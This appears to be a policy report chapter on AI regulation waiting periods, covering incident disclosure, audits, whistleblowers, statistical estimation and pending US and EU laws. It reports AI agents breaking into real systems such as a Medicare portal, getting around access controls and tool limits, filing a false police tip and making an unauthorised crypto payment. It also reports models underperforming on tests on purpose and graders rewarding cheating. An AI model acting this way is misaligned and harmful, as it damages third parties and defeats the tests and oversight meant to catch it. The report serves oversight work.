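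Companies could also try to game the trigger. They normally want high scores, which attract customers, but a trigger gives them a reason to want low ones. A developer could submit a weaker model, give it poor tools, or train it to fail at hacking and restore the skill later. AISI found that models can deliberately underperform on a test when told to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

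The agency should therefore run the tests itself, with its own tools and with tasks the developer has never seen. It can also compare the results with the model's other scores and look more closely at, for example, a model that leads in software engineering but fails to exploit a simple security flaw. The law should treat a refusal to submit a model as if the model had passed the tests, and impose a heavy fine for submitting a weaker model in its place. It should also protect employees who report that the company kept a stronger model back, because outsiders may have no other way to learn what the company has.

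## Checking what AI companies disclose

Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models, in logs, test results and unreleased models that outsiders seldom see. During a waiting period, the government depends on what developers choose or are required to disclose. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their own models misbehaving, which give a first indication of how complete and prompt such disclosures are.

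### What companies disclose, and to whom

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Companies commonly publish a *system card*, a long document on how they tested the model and what they found. The law lets them redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

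Other documents go only to the state. Developers send reports of critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and large developers also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, these summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets.

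| Document | Reason for it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | SB 53 | The public, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | SB 53 | Cal OES, and other officials if the state forwards it |
| Summary of risk from internal use | SB 53 | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |
| Serious incident report on the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office |
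| Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months | Company policy | The public |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of misbehaving models | Company choice | The public |

SB 53 exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law, so researchers have no right to see them, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Instead, Cal OES must send the governor and the Legislature an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, the state's calendar of required reports.

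Secrecy is useful here because an incident report may describe an unfixed security hole. There are also so few frontier developers that even the month of an incident could reveal which company was involved, so Cal OES may want to publish little more than the number of incidents. It could safely add which clause of the definition each incident met, whether the developer or someone else noticed it first, and how long incidents typically took to be discovered and reported.

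California's count of reports may be incomplete. Cal OES can designate an equivalent federal reporting rule, and a developer that follows that rule then counts as complying with SB 53. The federal rule doesn't have to require any reports to California, so if developers switched to it, California's count could drop to zero without any change in safety.

The attorney general or Cal OES may also forward full reports to legislators after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. During a waiting period, whoever certifies the figures for the decision rule should have a right to the full reports, so that access does not depend on another office's discretion.

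### How long the 2026 cases took to come out

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is the best documented of these cases because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics service and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The breach was public by September 24, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement.

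The breach therefore went undetected for up to 54 days, and OpenAI took at least another 29 to tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A deadline like SB 53's would have brought the email forward by about two weeks, but because it runs from discovery, it would not have helped detect the breach sooner. To do that, a law would have to make developers search their logs on a schedule, for example by reviewing every run with internet access within 30 days.

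The government was slow too. OpenAI's email about the breach sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A waiting period needs a named office with staff on duty to receive such notices.

The false police tip took about as long to emerge. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received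 "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its own report two days later. The press reports do not include the date Anthropic found the tip, so the delay could be due to slow detection, slow notification or both.

OpenAI set up a public page for rogue AI incidents after the Hugging Face intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 on it by mid-October, dating from January to October 6. OpenAI had added four that week, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

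The table adds two cases described below, in which OpenAI agents edited a German wiki and an Anthropic model broke into a real system during a test. All dates are in 2026.

| Event | Occurrence | Detection by the company | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during an Anthropic test | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| OpenAI agents' edits to a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before publication | Unknown | Early September, by outside researchers |
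| Medicare portal breach | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24, by the Australian government |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Unknown | Mid-October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Unknown | October 7 | October 9 |

Some of the evidence in these accounts goes well beyond what SB 53's form requires. In another of the June cases, an OpenAI agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. OpenAI disclosed that an automated grader, a second AI model that scored the agent's work, had not consistently flagged this behaviour and had marked some of the responses correct. This suggests a possible cause, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that when graders miss cheating they reward it, which makes it more likely in future. Researchers can test that idea, but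 they could not have formed it from a date and a short, plain description.

### Why the published cases are not a count

OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, according to documentation that outside researchers published. OpenAI had known for weeks, and then said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. If a company leaves out incidents similar to ones it has already disclosed, its disclosures can still be a useful catalogue of the ways its models fail, but they can't be used to work out how often each failure happens.

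OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Within two weeks it published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki case but would not say when. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the EU's deadline. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

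Anthropic also published examples rather than a total. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

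Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but readers have only Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal.

It is also hard to tell why most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June. The number may have fallen afterwards because OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, or because it searched the spring's logs more thoroughly than the summer's. To choose between these explanations, an analyst would need to know how many runs had internet access each month and how many of those OpenAI had reviewed. Dividing 19 by billions of runs could understate the rate, because many of those runs may never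 have reached a real website.

The clearest evidence about missed cases comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models read and wrote, from cybersecurity tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it came across another set that the first search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

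The first search had found three of the four break-ins now known. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in the first search. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and the search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Anthropic is therefore much less likely to have overlooked many similar break-ins, although the second search could also have missed a type of incident that Claude doesn't recognise. The fourth break-in came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to somebody else, so outside checks can be useful even when the outsider finds nothing.

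### The missing risk tiers

Outsiders can also compare what companies publish with what they promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May OpenAI had published the safety framework that the law requires. In it, the company promised to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

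OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate set of internal rules, and it said the May document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI had to publish them. OpenAI could argue that it met the requirement for cyberattacks under a different label, since it rated Astra "critical" for that risk. That defence is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it. If the allegation is right, OpenAI could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

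The case also exposes a weakness in SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, points out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them. A company that promised less would have been harder to accuse. A law that creates a waiting period should therefore list the assessments that every model report must contain. Readers could then notice if an assessment was missing, but they would still need access to the evidence behind each assessment to judge it.

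### Audits and embedded assessors

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" ethos that the California report by Bommasani and colleagues called for. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, defends this division of labour because companies hold much of the expertise, but concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects more bluntly that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The accusation against OpenAI fits that description, since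 it came from a watchdog and reached the public through a magazine.

Auditors and embedded assessors could verify what companies disclose. An auditor compares a company's claims with its records, usually after the fact. An embedded assessor works inside the company for longer, with access close to an employee's. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

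In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

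OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's right to comment on redactions is valuable because readers can't judge what Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment, but METR can. Delays matter too, because a report can't inform a legislature's vote if it arrives afterward. A waiting-period law could cap delays at, say, 30 days and require that the regulator receive the unredacted report immediately.

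Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand documents, whereas METR is there by invitation. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially, but an assessor who wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. The rules for a waiting period should therefore legally require companies to grant access and let the regulator choose the assessors.

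There may be few assessors to choose from. METR works inside both companies and also publishes the best-known measure of AI capabilities, so one mistake in its methods could affect several parts of the record. People also move between the companies and the bodies that check them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this shows bias, but it is a reason to pay for a second, unconnected team of assessors.

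#### Testing a company's search for incidents

An auditor can't establish how many incidents a company missed just by reading a random sample of transcripts. Suppose an auditor read 3,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged and found nothing new. By the rule for quiet records, up to one in 1,000 could still contain an incident, or about 9,200 incidents in total.

It would be more useful for the auditor to plant realistic fake incidents in the logs and count how many the company's search finds. If the search found 80 of 100, its detection rate would be about 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%. If the same search also found 20 genuine incidents, that would suggest about 25 in all. The estimate applies only to the kinds of incident that the auditor planted.

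### Whistleblowers

An employee may already know about a problem that an assessor would miss by not knowing what to ask for. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

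SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer on a product team who learned that the company had concealed a break-in might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but concealing an incident that falls below SB 53's threshold may not be illegal.

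A waiting period should protect everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, when they report missing or altered records or an event that meets the period's definition of an incident. Reports from covered employees, like those from developers, are exempt from the public records law, which helps to hide the employees' identities. The attorney general may forward both kinds of report to the Legislature.

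### Estimating the cases that nobody disclosed

The two-list method used earlier for the pharmacy's poisonings can also estimate how many AI incidents nobody disclosed. Ecologists call it capture-recapture. They use it to estimate the number of fish by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose developers disclose 40 incidents on other people's websites in a year, and a survey of website operators finds 30. Twelve incidents are on both lists, so the developers disclosed 40% of the operators' cases. If they disclosed the same share of all incidents, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of incidents on both lists.

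The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither. With only 12 matches, this estimate is imprecise. A standard small-sample correction gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

The estimate holds only if the lists are independent, and they seldom are. As with the poisonings, serious cases are more likely to appear on both lists. The invented example below has 180 incidents but the same totals as before.

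| | True number | Developers' list | Operators' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Minor | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

An analyst with only the bottom row would estimate 100 incidents and miss 80. If the reports recorded severity, the analyst could estimate each group separately, getting 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 serious incidents and 20 × 15 ÷ 2 = 150 minor ones, for the correct total of 180.

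Copying causes a worse error. If the operators included ten of their 30 cases only because they had read about them in a company's disclosure, those ten matches would not help estimate how many cases the company left out. Without them, the operators have 20 cases, two of which match, and the estimate rises to 40 × 20 ÷ 2 = 400. Two matches are too few to make that estimate reliable.

Many AI incident lists copy what companies have already disclosed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Comparing these incidents with the companies' disclosures would produce an almost perfect match without revealing missed cases. The OECD's monitor has the same problem. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is based on a news article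 about what OpenAI had discovered.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimated total too high. A company may not bother to disclose a case that outside researchers have already published, and journalists may ignore one that the company has already announced. An analyst may also fail to recognise that two reports describe the same event. If the analyst missed three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

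A better second list would come from people who notice events without the developer's help, such as security firms, the researchers who documented the wiki edits, and website operators who search their own server logs. Operators will miss many events. The Philadelphia police, for example, had the false tip in their own records but did not know about it until Anthropic told them. To make the search easier, a law could require developers to give operators the network addresses their agents use.

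Somebody then has to match the lists. Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic's October cases, because the company withheld the organisations' names. They won't be able to do it with California's annual summary either, because it will be anonymised. Cal OES receives the original reports, so it could match them and publish the estimated total without naming anyone.

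## Judging the waiting periods now proposed or in force

To learn whether rules would have prevented any incidents, legislators need figures from places with and without a rule. Even a complete count of incidents cannot show this on its own.

### What a comparison group adds

Suppose some states require pharmacies to test their dose chatbots before customers can use them, and other states do not. The table gives invented rates for the year before the rule starts and the year after.

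| Incidents per million users | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the rule | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| States without the rule | 10 | 12 | +2 |

To estimate the rule's effect, an analyst subtracts the change in the states without the rule from the change in the states with it, which gives −2 − 2 = −4 incidents per million users. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. An analyst who looked only at the states with the rule would see a fall of 2 and underestimate the effect, because harm would probably have risen there too without the rule.

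If a national ban had blocked rules in every state, the only finding would be the rise from 10 to 12. One side would blame the lack of rules, the other might say that customers had started asking harder questions, and nobody could settle the argument from the record.

The method assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule. That assumption fails if states regulate because harm is already rising faster there, so the analyst should check whether harm changed by the same amount in both groups in earlier years.

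The comparison also needs many users. With 5 million in each group, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −9.5 to +1.5, so the rule might have had no effect. With 20 million in each group, the interval runs from about −6.8 to −1.2.

Both groups also need the same reporting system. Suppose companies at first report half of all incidents, and the rule raises that share to three quarters in the states that adopt it. If the true rate in those states falls from 10 to 8, the reported rate rises from 5 to 6. In the other states, companies still report half of incidents and the true rate rises from 10 to 12, so the reported rate also rises from 5 to 6. The rule would appear to have had no effect.

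Companies can spoil the comparison by applying one state's rule everywhere. If every pharmacy chain tested its chatbot nationwide, the rate would fall to 8 incidents per million users in both groups, and the estimated effect would be zero even though the rule had prevented four per million in each. An analyst could partly correct for this by studying pharmacies that operate in only one state.

Harms that cross borders are a harder problem. A model trained in California can break into a computer in Australia, so incident counts by state are weak evidence about the effects of laws on model developers. The differences between state laws may also be small. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Laws that require what companies already do will not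 change the incident rate much.

Comparisons between states therefore work best for rules on how people use AI, such as those for pharmacy chatbots and hiring tools. To study rules on frontier developers, an analyst would have to compare the same companies before and after a law, or companies just above and below its size threshold. Either comparison would produce weak evidence because there are so few of these companies.

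### The case for uniform rules

Supporters of a single national law think the cost of 50 state experiments is too high. Erin Houchin, a Republican representative from Indiana, warns of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Thierer makes a similar argument about start-ups that cannot afford lawyers. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, adds that frontier model development suits national rules because it benefits from scale and affects national security.

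These are plausible arguments, but neither the press release nor the analysis puts a figure on the cost. A waiting period could collect the figures from a sample of firms of different sizes:

- staff hours and legal fees for each state law
- the extra cost of each further state, once a firm complies with the first
- products that firms delayed or withheld in a state, and for how long
- the number of AI firms that opened and closed in states with and without rules

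The second figure matters most for the argument about patchworks. Suppose complying with one state's law costs a firm $200,000. If nine other states have similar laws that cost $20,000 each, the total is $380,000, and a national law would save $180,000. If the ten laws conflict so badly that each costs $200,000, the total is $2 million, and a national law would save $1.8 million. Either way, a firm that could not afford the first $200,000 would still need an exemption.

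The three main state laws on frontier models look closer to the cheaper case. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds that California, New York and Illinois require similar safety frameworks and reports, with different deadlines. Many of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument about small firms is stronger for laws on chatbots or hiring software, which thousands of businesses use.

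Legislators could then weigh the cost against the effect. If testing chatbots costs pharmacies $500,000 a year per million users and prevents four incidents, each incident prevented costs $125,000. Whether that is expensive would depend on how severe the incidents are, which could range from a headache to a death.

### Staggered start dates

One compromise is to write a single rule and start it at different times in different states. Congress could draw lots and apply a chatbot rule to a third of the states in 2028, another third in 2029 and the rest in 2030. Companies would need only one compliance programme, and analysts would have two years of comparisons. Medical researchers use the same design, called a *stepped-wedge trial*, when they expect to give everyone a treatment eventually.

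The lottery prevents the states with the worst problems from all going first. Analysts should compare each new group only with states that have not started yet. If a rule's effect grows as companies get used to it, comparing new starters with earlier ones could make the rule look weaker than it is.

If the last group has 20 million users and the rule prevents four incidents per million users a year, a two-year delay for that group would allow 160 incidents that the rule would have prevented. Legislators could reduce that number by bringing the later dates forward if the first year's results were clear. Companies might also adopt the rule everywhere at once, which would end the comparison but protect people sooner.

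### Four cases and seven requirements

The table applies the seven requirements for active waiting to three American proposals or programmes and one European law. It includes the White House Accord, which is not strictly a waiting period because it doesn't postpone any rules, since voluntary commitments can serve as a reason to put off binding rules.

| Requirement | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act | EU postponement | White House Accord |
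|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and decision rule | No | No, but it tests forecasts about jobs | No | No |
| Reporting threshold | No | Partly | Written, but probably not yet binding | None among the dated commitments |
| Reports that arrive | No | Mostly | Unclear before the new dates | None among the dated commitments |
| Exposure and baselines | No | For jobs only | No, but there is time to collect them | None among the dated commitments |
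| Capability tracking | No | Partly | Only under separate rules for general-purpose models | Only through a separate scheme |
| Outside checks | No | Yes, for large developers | Mostly later | Partly |
| Comparison group | Only abroad | For the use of AI, not its development | For eight months | Yes, but a weak one |

#### The moratorium of 2025

The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws would have exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Negotiators shortened the ban from ten years to five, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

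The proposal set no questions to answer and required no reports. It covered both the development and the use of AI, so it would also have removed the most useful comparisons between states. Researchers could have compared the United States with Europe, but the two differ in so many other ways that the result would have convinced few people. Cutting the period to five years did not fix these problems.

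#### The Great American AI Act

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is much closer to active waiting. It would override state laws for three years, but only those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and it would require frontier developers to report incidents to CAISI. The draft gives its purpose as uniform federal oversight and does not describe the three years as time to learn.

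Developers would have to report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as under SB 53. The definition of an incident is wider than California's in that it requires no injury. It covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any loss of control of the model, and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably count.

The clause on failed measures is too vague. Read literally, it covers every time a user talks a model into answering a question it should refuse, which might happen thousands of times a day. Companies would have to decide which failures mattered, so their counts would not be comparable. The draft also omits California's clause on models that deceive their developers.

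The draft requires about as little information in a report as SB 53 does. The Commerce Department could issue a regulation requiring the model version and the number of people harmed, since the draft lets it set the "minimum quality" of reports. CAISI would send Congress an anonymised summary every year. State attorneys general could request the reports themselves, so access would not depend on one federal office.

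The proposal goes beyond SB 53 by requiring large developers to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor within a year and again every six months. The auditor could see unredacted records and would have to judge whether the company had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate.

The developer would still choose and presumably pay the auditor. The draft also protects auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This may persuade more firms to become auditors, but it removes a reason to be careful. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, which gives auditors some reason to be careful again. The threat of losing a licence might also discourage an auditor from admitting an earlier mistake.

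*Capability tracking.* CAISI would monitor trends in AI and report each year on new capabilities that matter for security. The draft does not require linked tests or fixed testing dates, and much of the work would rely on information that is public or voluntarily shared. When companies share information with CAISI under its general duties, the draft also bars any government from using it to regulate the activity concerned. This resembles the protection NASA offers pilots and might make companies more open. But if a voluntary test revealed a dangerous ability, officials might be unable to use the result to restrict that company's model.

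The draft's labour forecasts come closest to a testable claim, though they have nothing to do with safety. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Labor Department would pick at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and forecast employment in each two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The department would have to compare its forecasts with simple benchmarks, check their accuracy and keep every forecast and score in a public archive.

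If the forecasts are good, the true figure should fall within the range for about 60% of the occupations, or nine of 15. If it did so for only four, the forecasters would have been badly overconfident, since good forecasts would do that poorly only about 1% of the time. A real test should allow for the possibility that one recession could push many occupations outside their ranges together. CAISI could publish similar forecasts of safety incidents, and legislators could attach a consequence to each range.

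The draft would also add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to estimate AI's share of the job losses in some mass layoffs. These measures would provide figures on exposure to AI and on one kind of harm, job losses. The draft would not collect comparable figures on how much people use frontier models, so nobody could turn the safety reports into rates.

The bill's official summary lists no study of the effects of barring states from regulating model development, and the section that overrides state laws doesn't require one. CAISI would have to tell Congress each year which powers it lacked and what new legislation might be needed, but this review concerns CAISI's own duties.

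The draft does order a GAO report on "regulatory impediments to innovation", due after one year. GAO would look for federal laws that slow AI down, assess how well agencies use AI, review liquid cooling in data centres, and recommend ways to speed up innovation. It would not examine the state laws that Congress had overridden or the harm they might have prevented.

*Dates that do not fit.* Suppose the draft became law on January 1, 2027. The table shows what would follow.

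| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The pre-emption begins |
| June 30, 2027 | Deadline for CAISI to open a channel for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for safety frameworks, the first audits, the GAO report and CAISI's first incident summary |
| January 1, 2030 | The pre-emption, reporting duties, audit duties and legal basis for CAISI all expire |

The Future of Privacy Forum expects the pre-emption to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. If courts agreed, California could lose its incident reports six months before the federal channel opened. The third annual summary would be due on the day the duty to write it expired, so Congress would have only two summaries when it had to decide whether to renew the pre-emption. The first would cover about six months of reports.

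The draft's main advantage as an experiment is that states could still regulate how people use AI, which is where comparisons between states work best. But the boundary between use and development is uncertain because, as the American Action Forum points out, companies keep changing models after release. If a state law required a chatbot to handle suicidal users differently, the developer might have to retrain its model. A company could then argue that the state was regulating development, and three years may pass before the courts decide.

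The pre-emption is also broader than the new federal duties. It applies to laws on the development of any AI model, while the duties apply only to frontier models made by companies with more than $50 million in revenue. The developer of a small medical model would be exempt from state rules on development and would have no new federal duty to report.

A few amendments would fix most of these problems. Congress could delay the pre-emption until the federal reporting channel opens, and have the reporting duty outlast the pre-emption by a year. GAO could spend the second year studying what the overridden laws would have required and which incidents they might have prevented. Congress could also write down which findings would justify a renewal before the vote takes place.

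#### The EU's postponement

The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI through an amendment to the AI Act, which took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Rules on stand-alone systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess credit, now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules on AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

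The reason for the delay was mainly practical. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Anyone can check in December 2027 whether the standards exist, so this delay has a clearer test than the spaceflight period had. But success would show only that companies were ready to comply, not whether high-risk systems had hurt people in the meantime or whether the rules were the right ones.

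Monitoring is the weak point of the delay. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but regulators probably cannot enforce this until the rules that define those systems apply. According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site, other parts of the Act still apply from August 2, 2026, including the AI Office's full enforcement role. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must therefore still report serious incidents, while a company that makes a biased hiring tool may not have to report any until the end of 2027.

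National authorities could use the extra time to collect baseline data. They could test a sample of hiring tools in 2027 and again in 2029 to see whether the tools had become fairer, using tools sold outside the EU as a comparison. The two start dates also create eight months in which the rules cover stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, but not systems built into products such as medical devices. Comparing the two groups would be a poor natural experiment because they cause different harms.

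Because the postponed rules will start automatically, companies that oppose them have a reason to collect evidence that their products are safe.

#### The White House Accord

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

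The deadlines are useful because anyone can check whether a company has met them. But companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so early audits may measure different things at different companies. To make the results comparable, the White House could ask every auditor to answer the same short list of questions, including how many incidents the company found and how it searched for them.

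None of the dated commitments produces a count of harm or a measure of use. A separate executive order from June 2026 invites developers to share some models with the government for security tests before release, but that scheme is voluntary too. A company that stopped cooperating would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure. That risk may be enough to keep a large company cooperating, but it would not guarantee a complete record.

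The Accord leaves the states free to act. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, so the country will have voluntary and binding versions of some duties at once. Because the same companies face both, an analyst could not easily tell which version had changed their behaviour. Comparing companies that signed with those that did not would be misleading, because the more careful companies may have been more willing to sign.

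### The federal bills in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the current proposals for a national law on frontier AI. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft that its sponsors released for comment. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft.

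The FRONTIER Act is probably not a waiting period. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no end date for the Act's pre-emption of state law, and without one Congress would have no set time to review the evidence. The pre-emption would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

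Its definition of an incident is better than the earlier draft's. The definition drops the vague clause on failed measures, restores the one on deceptive models, and still counts stolen weights as incidents when nobody is hurt. The text also corrects the incentive for auditors, who could keep their licences if they had identified a problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

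Other changes would weaken the record. GAO would report every year, but only on the market for auditors and their independence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the reporting duty. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill also drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could still use the confidential reporting channel but would have less protection against being fired for it.

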